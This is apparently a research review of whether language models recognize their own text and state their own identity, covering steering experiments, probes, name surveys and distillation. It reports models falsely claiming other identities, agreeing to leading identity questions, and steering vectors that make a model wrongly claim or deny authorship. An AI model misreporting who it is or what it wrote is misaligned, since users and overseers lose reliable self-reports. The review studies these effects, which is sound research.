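The advantage appeared before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its own fresh outputs. The two earlier stages used text that the model hadn't just generated. This complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's view that an assistant learns to recognize its text from exposure to its own outputs, because the entropy effect, at least, doesn't seem to require that exposure.

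G. and Lindsey suggest instead that post-training may make a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens. Reading unsurprising tokens may then make the model more confident about the tokens that follow.

### Predictable text and recognized text

The second step in that chain can be tested. A token's surprise, S, is the negative log of the probability that the model gave it. On average, the surprise of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities equals the entropy, H. G. and Lindsey took a fixed passage, added one token and measured how much the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

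ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

Here a is the model's sensitivity to unexpected tokens, and β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The base model and the assistant had similar values of a, but β was close to zero for the base model and strongly negative for the assistant in a chat. The assistant's entropy therefore fell during a chat even after tokens that were no more predictable than expected. Altering the activations that track surprise raised or lowered entropy as expected from the formula.

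This mechanism could lower entropy on a model's own text even if the model does not represent who wrote it. Text by another author would have the same effect if it were just as predictable to the model. G. and Lindsey call the entropy effect implicit recognition, but they leave open how the model distinguishes its own text from other text.

One control suggests that more than predictability is involved. Llama processed conversations in which the assistant's replies were either its own or Qwen-2.5-3B's. The activations that track entropy and surprise pointed in almost unrelated directions in the two cases, so the source of the replies affected both how large these quantities were and how Llama represented them. But Qwen-2.5-3B is a far smaller model, and a difference in quality may have contributed.

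### Detecting inserted words

A model can also report that someone has put words into its reply, and it appears to do this in a different way. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its reply. For example, they asked it to think of a food and started its reply with "Haggis is". For five such topics, Llama gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its reply contained inserted words.

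The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. Swapping in the haggis activations when Llama had freely chosen a food could cause the opposite error, making it wrongly report an insertion. The researchers produced this error in all eight topics they tried. Llama was evidently comparing its reply with what the request had led it to plan.

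To see whether this comparison relied on entropy or surprise, the researchers split the change in activations into two parts. The part along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on Llama's verdict, while the rest had the full effect. A model could therefore have lower entropy on its own text and still be unable to use that difference in its verdict.

But this test doesn't compare authors, because the inserted words came from Llama's own answer to the haggis request. In one sense, Llama was denying that it had written its own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result in Claude Opus 4.1. The model called an inserted word, "bread", an accident, but accepted it as intended after Lindsey added activations representing bread to an earlier part of the conversation. A model that is shown its own old essay in a new conversation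 has no earlier intention to check, so it has to rely on the essay itself.

### One model playing many characters

G. compared Llama-3.1-70B's summaries with text written by humans, by its base model, and by Llama in character. Llama readily labeled both its own summaries and its base model's as its own, but not human ones.

The paper's introduction also states that Llama can very accurately tell its own text from that of other language models, but the data don't support this. The paper doesn't name any other company's model as a source of the texts. The only different model it names is the base model, and Llama labeled that model's summaries as its own. Llama did the same with summaries in a condition the paper calls "instruct-off-policy". G. suggests that Llama treated both kinds as text it could have produced, which is a looser standard than having written them.

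Most of the paper is about characters that Llama plays. Llama summarized 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged the summaries as each of those characters and as the default assistant. This gives a matrix of 23 readers and 22 writers, where each entry is the probability that Llama, playing the reader, assigned to having written the writer's summaries.

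The average was 0.78 when the reader and the writer were the same character, and no other reader claimed a character's text more strongly than that character did. But some characters also claimed another character's text, and this was not always mutual. As the pirate, Llama put 0.97 on having written the dragon's summaries, but as the dragon, it put only 0.30 on having written the pirate's.

Entropy helps to explain these results. When Llama judged as the default assistant, it was less likely to claim a summary if its entropy on the text was much higher than the writer's had been. The correlation was −0.81. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, comparing the reader with the writer didn't work. A better predictor was

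entropy as the default assistant − entropy as the current character,

with both measured on the same summary. Suppose Llama's entropy on a summary is 2.3 nats as the default assistant and 1.5 as the pirate. The difference of 0.8 favors a claim, because the text suits the pirate better than the assistant. A dragon's summary can pass this test even though the pirate didn't write it. For a plainer summary, the figures might be 0.9 and 1.1, and the difference of −0.2 counts against a claim.

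G. tested whether the default assistant was special by trying each of the 22 characters in its place. The assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive readers. G. speculates that an instruction to play a character shifts the model's activations away from its default state. The model can then draw on both the current character and the default, but nothing in the prompt describes any other writer. G. describes this as a form of the likelihood-ratio test in which the assistant stands for "someone else".

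The default assistant can't serve as its own reference, because the difference would always be zero. The base model didn't work well as a reference for readers resembling the assistant either. So the formula doesn't cover the most common case, a user asking an ordinary assistant whether it wrote something.

Llama wrote every summary in the matrix, so the results show how it responds to different styles, not whether it can recognize a particular model's text. They suggest that Llama, as the default assistant, claims text as its own when it resembles its usual writing. If so, it might also claim summaries by Qwen or Gemma. Adding such summaries to the matrix would be a simple test.

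G. also pushed Llama's activations along a direction associated with entropy. A strong push toward low entropy made Llama claim summaries as its own with a probability of about 0.99, whether it or a person had written them. A strong push toward high entropy lowered that probability to about 0.05 for both. Entropy therefore seems to affect explicit claims about quoted text, though not verdicts about inserted words. But these pushes changed how readily Llama claimed any text and removed its ability to tell its own from a person's.

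### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery found a vector, or direction in activation space, linked to authorship claims in Llama3-8b-Instruct. They showed the model pairs of texts, one its own and one human, and asked who had written each, with answers such as "Me" and "Someone else". They kept 290 pairs in which it had judged both texts correctly. To get the vector, they subtracted the model's average activations for the human texts from those for its own, then removed components related to merely saying "yes", "A" or "I".

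Adding the vector in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text in the test, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them, regardless of the actual author. With the vector added, the model claimed a news report about election lawsuits that it had previously attributed to a journalist. In a multiple-choice question, it answered that it was Optimus Prime, Tesla's humanoid robot.

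These experiments show that the vector can control the model's answer, but adding it artificially might do that even if the model didn't normally use it. The researchers therefore also removed the vector. The model then claimed authorship less than 30% of the time, down from about 50%, again regardless of who had written the text, so it does rely on the vector when it claims authorship. Removing the vector didn't affect its answers to unrelated questions.

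The vector also affected how the model read a text. Adding it only to the tokens of one text in a pair could switch the model's choice to that text. Removing it from the texts had a much weaker effect. It made the model less confident in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. Most of the information the model used to judge a text must therefore lie outside this vector.

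The vector probably represents assistant style in part, because it came from a contrast with human text alone. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and supportive, including advice to take things "one step at a time", and GPT-4 or Claude 2 could easily have written them. The texts that activated it least included angry forum posts and technical prose. When the researchers added far too much of the vector, the model repeated that it was good.

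The vector is also related to the idea of self. The words most closely associated with it included "my" and "I" at one end and "their" and "other" at the opposite end. Post-training may link the idea of self to the idea of a helpful assistant, by teaching the model that "I" refers to one. To separate the two ideas, the researchers would have to build a vector from the model's own text and other assistants' text, and test whether it still controlled authorship claims.

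The vector was more active on the assistant's texts than on human ones in both the base model and the assistant. This activity correlated with the answers only in the assistant, and the correlations were weak, at about 0.11 to 0.14 in magnitude. The base model registered a difference between the two kinds of text but didn't use it to answer the question.

### Reading authorship from activations

A classifier can sometimes tell from a model's activations whether the model is reading its own text, even when the model's answers don't reveal this. *LLM Self-Recognition* trained simple classifiers on the activations of four small models as they read their own news summaries and human-written ones. Given one summary of each kind, the classifiers scored the model's higher in 98.6% to 100% of comparisons. They worked even when the model was given only the summary, without the article or the instructions.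 Removing capital letters and punctuation and matching the summaries' lengths changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Predictability couldn't replace the activations in this test, because it separated the two kinds of summary well only when the model also saw the original prompt. Without the prompt, it did no better than guessing for the three Llama models, and for Ministral-3-8B it usually pointed to the human summary.

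The paper describes its classifiers as detecting the model's ability to recognize itself, but one of its checks suggests otherwise. The team ran each classifier on the same model's activations as before, but replaced that model's summaries with another model's. An answer counted as correct if the classifier still separated the machine-written summaries from the human ones. The table gives the accuracy, with each classifier's own model in bold.

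| Classifier trained on | Ministral-3-8B's text | Llama-3.1-8B's text | Llama-3.2-3B's text | Llama-3.2-1B's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | **99.9%** | 80.9% | 80.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | **98.0%** | 96.3% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% | 96.5% | **98.0%** | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.1% | 94.9% | 95.1% | **97.7%** |

High accuracy outside the bold figures means that a classifier trained to detect one model's text also detects another's. All three Llama classifiers were slightly more accurate on Ministral's text than on their own model's. They had evidently learned to detect machine-written summaries in general, and they were no more likely to detect text from a related model than from an unrelated one.

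The Ministral classifier was more selective. If half of its test summaries were human and it rejected nearly all of those, it accepted about 54% to 62% of the Llama summaries. Length may be part of the reason. Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens, compared with 27 to 31 for the Llama models and 26 for people, so a classifier trained on Ministral's text could label a shorter summary as human.

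The same paper includes a test with several machine authors, all altered copies of one model. While each copy wrote, the team added a different random vector to its activations. A classifier scored about 99% at telling which of two altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B had written a text. This shows that a developer can add a hidden mark and recover it later, but not that unaltered models leave marks of their own or that a model could use one to recognize its own text.

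### When the answer doesn't use the information

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied why information about a text's source fails to reach a model's answers. Six open base models and their assistant versions read human and machine-written German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the human texts from the machine-written ones well, but the models' own answers did not. The models often gave "AI" a higher probability for human texts than for machine-written ones. On average, post-training made the answers worse.

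The models must have been misinterpreting the evidence, because a mere bias against answering "AI" would have lowered the probability of that answer for both kinds of text. A model in a pair test can make a similar error by detecting a difference between the texts but attributing it to the wrong author. Training one model on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved its answers on the newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on the chat messages.

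In a pilot for the study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages that included some of their own. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude at most 14%. Yet Claude's confidence ratings ranked machine-written messages above human ones more often than not, scoring 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt (guessing scores 0.5). The ratings therefore contained information missing from Claude's labels, but only about whether a message was machine-written, not about which model wrote it.

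Activations that separate two kinds of text may also reveal less about the model than they seem to. Laubrock found that counts of words and short phrases separated the texts well too, so any system that keeps track of the words it reads will contain enough information for a classifier to separate them, whether or not the system represents authorship.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) applies a similar explanation to self-recognition, using text from the model itself, humans and ChatGPT. It argues that models fail single-text tests because information about authorship in their activations gets lost before they answer. Editing the activations, a method the paper calls Cognitive Surgery, improved the answers. This supports the view that the activations held usable information, but because researchers chose the edit, it may also have supplied information the model lacked about which kind of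 text was its own.

### The label on a message

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AwarenessBench, wrote short neutral descriptions and inserted each into a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message. Only the label and its formatting changed between versions. The study did not compare a model's own text with human text or other models' text.

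In 13 of 25 open models, the activations for the assistant's version differed from those for the other two, a difference the researchers call a self-index. Seven of those 13 models could also identify the assistant's message as their own, and none of the other 12 could. The researchers replaced a small part of the activations in six of the seven with values from the user's version, and those six models almost entirely stopped identifying the message as their own.

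This is strong evidence about how models keep track of who said what in a conversation. But to pass this test, a model must identify text that a researcher wrote as its own, which it can do by using the label. Even small formatting details can matter. When Li and colleagues removed an empty block that normally precedes an assistant message in conversations with Qwen3.8-27B, the probability that the model identified the message as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

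The label can also interfere with tests of authorship. An experimenter who inserts a text as the assistant's earlier message labels it as the model's own, whoever wrote it. This may partly explain why median accuracy fell when St. Amand and colleagues presented texts this way. G. and Lindsey avoided the problem in their comparison of five models by giving every author's answers the same label, so the label can't explain why each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

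## Surveys of models that give another model's name

In 2023, users noticed that Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to accept that OpenAI had developed it. It also sent a user who wanted technical details to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT and blamed training data that mentioned OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such false identity claims were and tested whether copying caused them.

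Researchers asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping at a model's first error. Seven models (26%) made an error. Spark made none, but iFlytek had evidently corrected it. The count includes vague or inaccurate self-descriptions as well as wrong names. The most common error was naming the wrong creator (63% of errors), and models almost never introduced themselves by another model's name.

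### Copying or hallucination

If a company has simply relabeled another company's model, the two should write alike. Li and colleagues therefore gave the confused models, and the models they had claimed to be, the same questions. They compared how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If pₖ and qₖ are two models' frequencies for part of speech k, the distance between the models is

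d = √(Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²).

The measure put two sizes of GPT-2 only 0.9 apart, which suggested that it could detect closely related models. The models that gave another model's name were much further from the models they named, so the team concluded that they were hallucinating and were not copies.

The result is evidence against relabeling, but it doesn't rule out training on another model's outputs. A model could learn the sentence "I was developed by OpenAI" from ChatGPT's answers without learning to use nouns as often as ChatGPT does. The measure was also unstable, since DeepSeek and Yi, which come from different companies, looked alike on one set of questions and quite different on another.

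### Two larger surveys

*Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a 2026 post on an online forum, reports a survey of 102 models. Each model received 56 requests, drawn from 32 different prompts in English and Chinese, some of them repeated. The prompts included "What is your name?" and plain greetings. A program searched the answers, and any written reasoning before them, for the names of other models and developers. The number of models that gave a wrong name at least once is 36 in the post's introduction and 38 in its results section. The higher figure fits the post's count of 64 of the 102 models that always gave their official name.

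DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest error rate, at 77%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was second at 39%. The DeepSeek model's reasoning included a reminder to answer "As ChatGPT". A user who saw only the final answer would have missed some of these errors.

In a larger follow-up, 190 models each answered eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini extracted the name from each answer. About 60% of the models gave a name outside their own family at least once, but about 8% of all answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong in less than 1% of its answers.

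These figures are consistent if a minority of models make most of the errors. The half of the models at or below the median contributes at most half a percentage point to the overall 8%, so the other half must average at least about 15%.

The share of models that ever give a wrong name also depends on how often the researcher asks. If a model errs with probability p on each independent question, the chance of at least one error in n answers is

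1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives another model's name in 0.5% of its answers, the chance that it does so at least once is 24% in 56 answers and 80% in 320. The rise in the share of models that did so, from over a third in the first survey to 60% in the second, therefore doesn't show that the problem was getting worse.

### Hidden instructions

A company that provides access to a model can add a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. These prompts often contain the model's name. 16x Eval, a company that publishes model evaluations, points out that Anthropic's published system prompts begin "The assistant is Claude, created by Anthropic." A model given this sentence can repeat it, whatever it learned in training. A hidden prompt with a different name could cause a model to give the wrong name when it otherwise wouldn't.

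Both surveys reached most of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and both screened for hidden prompts by counting tokens. The word "hi" should use no more than about ten tokens, including the formatting around it. If a provider reports many more, it has probably added text to the prompt. The first survey excluded 25 models because every available provider failed this check. The second started with 238 models, kept the 180 that had at least one provider that passed, and added ten open models that its author ran separately.

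Screening for hidden prompts can affect comparisons between models. The first survey excluded Grok 4.1 because of hidden prompts. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) also used OpenRouter but doesn't report checking for them. It found that Grok 4.1 Fast almost never gave a wrong name, which may reflect a provider's instructions as much as the model's training. Ordinary chatbots usually have a system prompt, though, so the screened surveys probably overstate how often chatbot users would see a wrong name.

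A provider can affect the result even if it adds no text. In the 190-model survey, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than directly from Anthropic. A provider can also supply a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a check of 96 services that found one such substitution and two unexplained discrepancies.

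### From ChatGPT to a mix of names

For a while after ChatGPT's release, nearly every assistant without firm training on its own name called itself ChatGPT. The 102-model survey attributes this to a lack of other examples, since most text about AI assistants described ChatGPT. One reader of the survey replied that models trained on pre-2022 text and never taught a name may call themselves Siri or Alexa. The reader gave no data, but the suggestion shows how a model could pick up a famous product's name without training on that product's outputs.

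*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that 11 of 41 commercial models named another company as their developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek, four named Anthropic and two gave other answers. These add up to more than 11 because some models named different developers in different conversations. StepFun's model, for example, named both OpenAI and DeepSeek. The 11 do not include models that named the right developer but the wrong version.

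*Data Explorer*, a set of results from ZenMux, a company that sells access to models, covers newer models, including several from late 2026. It contains 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models named their own developer in 84.5% of answers and another developer in 8.2%. In the rest, they refused or named no developer, as in "I'm an AI". Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro named their own developer every time. ZenMux doesn't say how it handled hidden prompts, so some of these results may reflect instructions from a provider.

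When models named the wrong developer, they named OpenAI 37% of the time, Anthropic 29% and Google 13%. Half of the false claims to be from OpenAI came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without it, Anthropic would have been the most common wrong answer. Three models, from DeepSeek, Meituan and Tencent, produced 55% of all wrong answers, so these totals reflect a few models more than the industry.

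How often a model identifies itself correctly can change considerably between versions. DeepSeek V4 Flash named its own developer in 96.6% of answers, but V4.1 Flash did so in 8.4%. By contrast, Krishna and Jain found that direct false claims fell from 61% of conversations with Kimi K2.5 to 11% with Kimi K2.6, and from 74% with Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% with Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest, without having tested it, that the developers trained the newer models more firmly on their identity.

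### Stable and scattered names

Two models with the same error rate can make very different errors. In the 190-model survey, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and a later release of K2 gave the name Claude in about 95% to 100% of their wrong answers. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common one made up less than half of its errors. The Kimi models had evidently learned to give the name Claude, while Perceptron Mk1 seems to have had no settled name.

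ZenMux's results show the same contrast. The last column of the table gives the share of a model's wrong answers that named the wrong developer it gave most often.

| Model | Names its own developer | Most common wrong developer | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% | OpenAI | over 99% |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | 64.2% | Google | 97% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code (ByteDance) | 54.9% | OpenAI | 65% |
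| LongCat 2.5 Preview (Meituan) | 9.8% | Anthropic | 53% |
| Hy3 Preview (Tencent) | 32.2% | Anthropic | 44% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and LongCat were about equally bad at naming their own developers, but nearly all of DeepSeek's wrong answers named OpenAI. LongCat's wrong answers look like guesses, since they named dozens of organizations, including Ford and Zoom.

Repeatedly giving the same wrong name is better evidence of a specific influence in training than giving several different ones. That influence could be another model's outputs; Anthropic has accused Moonshot, among others, of training on Claude's. It could also be ordinary web text that associates assistants with one famous name. Copying from any single model does not easily explain several different wrong names.

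A model can also give the same name repeatedly without defending it. In the 102-model survey, Kimi K2.5 responded to the suggestion that it wasn't Claude by saying in one conversation that it would be skeptical, and in another that it would have to take the idea seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had named Google as its developer, corrected itself as soon as it was told its real name.

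### The effect of language

The 190 models gave wrong names least often in English and most often in Japanese. Differences between languages were much larger within single models than in the pooled figures. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in response to Chinese prompts. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had high error rates in Korean, Russian and Spanish but made no errors in Chinese.

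In ZenMux's tests, Tencent's Hy3 Preview named Tencent in 98.2% of its answers in simplified Chinese but 0.9% of its answers in French. One plausible explanation is that Tencent used mainly Chinese text to teach the model who made it, and what it learned didn't carry over to other languages. If so, a model's knowledge of its own name can depend on the wording of the question, much like a memorized reply.

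That wouldn't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which named Anthropic in 99.1% of its answers in traditional Chinese but only 67.3% in simplified Chinese. Its wrong answers mostly named DeepSeek. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, where an AI assistant mentioned in a text is more likely to be DeepSeek, so the model may have given that name because it associated it with the script.

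The surveys don't agree on every model, however. In the 102-model survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified itself only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT when asked its name and naming DeepSeek when asked who developed it. In ZenMux's tests, it always identified itself correctly in Chinese and did worst in French. Differences in the questions or the providers could explain the disagreement, so a language effect found in one survey needs confirmation from another.

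### Leading questions and invented names

Most questions in these surveys were open, so the model had to supply a name. A question such as "Are you Claude?" already contains a name, and a model that tends to agree with its user may say yes. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 case in which a user asked Google's chatbot Bard, in Chinese, whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes and kept to this answer when the user switched to English.

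The 190-model survey asked each model whether it was ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen or one of seven other real models, leaving out the model's own family. It also asked about three invented models, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. No model can have learned from training data that it is Solace, so a "yes" shows only a readiness to agree. If a model says yes to "Are you Claude?" 30% of the time and to the invented names 25% of the time, only the five-percentage-point difference suggests a particular association with Claude.

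Models accepted Qwen most readily, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. Invented names can't control for how familiar a real name is, but Llama is very well known and was still almost never accepted, so familiarity alone doesn't make a model accept a name. The order also differs from the one for open questions, where models mostly called themselves ChatGPT or Claude.

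Some models are rarely misled by false suggestions about their identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 320 trials in which four reasoning models were asked questions that suggested a false identity. The models named their correct family in 314 trials. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without reasoning first, were more easily misled, particularly into accepting that they were Claude.

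Krishna and Jain tested 16 models with indirect questions. One question asked the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself and complete a label beginning "This creation was developed by". If the model avoided answering, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. The rates for Kimi K2.5 and Step 3.5 Flash were 61% and 66%, compared with 39% and 27% in the 102-model survey.

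Indirect questions may reveal associations that a model's trained answer normally hides, but they can also lead the model to write fiction. A model that names OpenAI while playing along with a detective story may not be making a claim about itself. Krishna and Jain tried to score such answers separately from claims a model makes about itself, but when they checked a sample by hand, the scoring model had not separated the two consistently.

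### Names and the recognition of text

None of these surveys asked models to identify who wrote a text, and how reliably a model names its own developer poorly predicts how well it can do that. GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI as its developer in all of ZenMux's tests, but it often named the wrong developer for the texts in the study by Desai and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 was equally reliable about its own developer and far better at attributing texts.

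A model that gives the wrong name can still have its own signature. Kimi K2.5, for example, could call itself Claude and still have habits that set it apart from every Claude model. *Forty Questions* describes a method that uses forty one-word replies to requests such as "Name a color" to identify which of 94 models wrote them. The method is right 92.5% of the time, against about 1% for guessing, and it doesn't rely on what the model calls itself.

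Surveys of the names that models give themselves are most useful for interpreting candidate-list tests. Suppose Kimi K2.5 recognizes a text as its own but believes that its name is Claude. If the list contains both names, it will choose "Claude" and the experimenter will record a failure. Experimenters who use a list should therefore first check what name the model gives. Even the ten questions that Bai and colleagues put to each model aren't enough, because a model that gives a wrong name in 8% of its answers would still get all ten right 43% of the time.

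Models that misidentify themselves mostly say they are GPT or Claude, and the models in that study also credited most texts to those two names. Confusion about their own identity can't be the main cause, since only GLM-4.5 ever gave a wrong name there. Both patterns could come from how often the two names appear in training data. A name may also bring a style or a set of behaviors with it, which *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* tests by telling models that they are Claude and checking whether their behavior changes.

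## Does training on another model's outputs carry over its identity and style?

Experiments show that training a model on another model's outputs can pass on both the other model's name and its style. But a model can also learn a wrong name in other ways, so a chatbot that gives another model's name wasn't necessarily trained on that model's outputs, although users often conclude that it was. It also doesn't necessarily write like the model it names.

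### Three explanations for a wrong name

The most discussed explanation is distillation. If a developer trains a new model (the student) on answers from an existing one (the teacher), and some of those answers include "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the student may learn to repeat the sentence. If this explanation is right, the student should keep giving the same wrong name and pick up some of the teacher's style, and deleting every mention of the name from the training answers should stop the student from giving it.

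Text on the web could have the same effect without deliberate copying. People post their conversations with chatbots, and developers who collect web text for pretraining collect these too. If this happens, base models should sometimes give the wrong name for themselves before any post-training, and the name should depend on which names were common on the web at the time and in the language of the question. Every developer's models should be at risk, including those that other developers copy.

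A model may also call itself ChatGPT because that is the name most often attached to AI assistants in its training data. This can happen if post-training teaches it that it is an AI assistant but not which one. News articles about ChatGPT would be enough, even if the data included nothing ChatGPT wrote. If this explanation is right, training a base model on helpful answers written by people should make it call itself ChatGPT more often, because it would start to act like an assistant.

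### DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT

The best-known case is DeepSeek V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. When a user asked what model it was, it replied "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture", according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. On December 27, the machine-learning researcher Lucas Beyer asked for eight answers, and five named ChatGPT. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* later found a rate of only 16% for the same model with a wider range of prompts, including plain greetings.

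Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, looked for signs of copying in DeepSeek V3's other answers. A language model graded, from 1 to 5, how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, DeepSeek V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. Distillation from GPT-4o would produce this pattern, but the questions included mathematics problems, and two models that solve a problem correctly will often give similar answers.

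The team also used prompts designed to override a model's usual description of itself. Base models claimed a false identity far more often than the assistants built from them. The rate was 20.8% for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.1% for the assistant, and 28.8% for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 8.2% for the assistant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the base models are more heavily distilled. Web text is at least as good an explanation, since a base model's training data includes text about many assistants and the model has not yet been trained to be a particular one.

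A wrong name does not prove distillation, because models from companies that had little reason to copy also misidentify themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has called itself DeepSeek in Chinese. In the survey of 190 models, a Claude model introduced itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen, and in another answer Claude said in Russian that it was DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues, in their earlier survey of 27 models, report that Google's Gemini Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. The simplest explanation is that these models' training data included a lot of text by or about Chinese assistants, particularly in Chinese.

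### Training on answers with the names removed

The most informative experiment is in an online post, *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. The researchers trained open models on a teacher model's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after filtering out every question or answer that mentioned AI or the name of a model or company. For comparison, they trained other copies of the same models on human-written answers to the questions. They then asked each trained model 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

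Before this training, the base model OLMo-3-32B called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers and Claude in 4.0%. Training on the human answers raised the GPT figure to 45.5%. No chatbot had written those answers, so the rise supports the idea that a model guesses its identity. The model became more likely to name some AI model, and more likely to choose GPT when it did.

Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the GPT figure further, to 70.5%. Claude's answers had a larger effect. OLMo called itself Claude in 52.8% of answers after training on Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.0% after Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. The researchers trained only one copy for each comparison, so small differences may be due to chance, but chance can't easily explain a jump of 50 percentage points.

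Since the answers contained no names, OLMo must have connected their style with a name it already knew. The post suggests that a model learns in pretraining what Claude's writing looks like and that its author is called "Claude". Training on Claude's answers would then make the model write that way and give Claude's name when asked for its own.

Several results support this account:

- All but one of the nine base models called themselves GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. The exception was Pythia, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Only the newer models showed a similar effect with Claude, and only the newest with Gemini.
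- OLMo 3's pretraining text contains 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Training on answers from DeepSeek V3 had little effect on the name it gave.
- Trained models tended to name an older, more famous relative of their teacher. After learning from Claude Sonnet 4, a Qwen model said that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers also tested style directly. They had another model rewrite Claude's answers in "caveman" English, with sentences such as "Brazil have many cities", and remove the formatting. This eliminated almost all of the effect in two of three assistant models. In the third, DeepSeek V3.1, claims to be Claude still rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 66 before the rewrite, so something in the content of the answers must also have mattered.

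A model trained on Claude's answers can call itself Claude even when those answers never mention the name. This weakens a common reason for doubting that a company distilled Claude, which is that the company could easily have replaced "Claude" with its own name. It can take only 1,000 answers to produce the name, which weakens another common argument, that the name is a sign of copying on a huge scale.

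Post-training that teaches a model its real name can also hide the effect. Among ten assistant models, the Nemotron models hardly changed, while a large Qwen 3.5 model called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Claude's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. The base versions of two other models changed much more than their assistant versions. A model that always gives its own name may therefore still have learned from another model's outputs.

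### Anthropic's allegation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleged that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

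Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It reports that some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The post doesn't include the records, so outsiders can't check this evidence.

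In the *Fortune* report *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes no reply from any of the three companies but describes a skeptical reaction online. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had itself been accused of overreaching in its data collection, including in a case over scraping Reddit. This charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether Anthropic's allegation is true.

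Even if the figures are right, they don't show how much of Claude's style the other models would have picked up. According to Anthropic, the companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a model can be trained on those grades without being trained on any of Claude's prose. Training on 3 million pieces of code might change a model's conversational style less than training on 1,000 chatty replies.

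### Kimi K3 and the name Claude

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and users soon noticed it calling itself Claude. *On Kimi K3*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one user who saw this about one time in ten. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude is clearly part of the reason for the model's abilities, but nowhere near all of it.

On July 17, researchers running an identity-swap experiment asked Kimi K3 who it was, with no other instructions, and it said Claude in four of ten runs. When they repeated the test on July 20, it said Kimi all ten times, and it never claimed to be Claude in 40 answers across four versions of the test. If the true rate had still been 40%, the chance of ten runs without a Claude answer would have been 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed how it served the model, which could be as simple as adding a hidden instruction.

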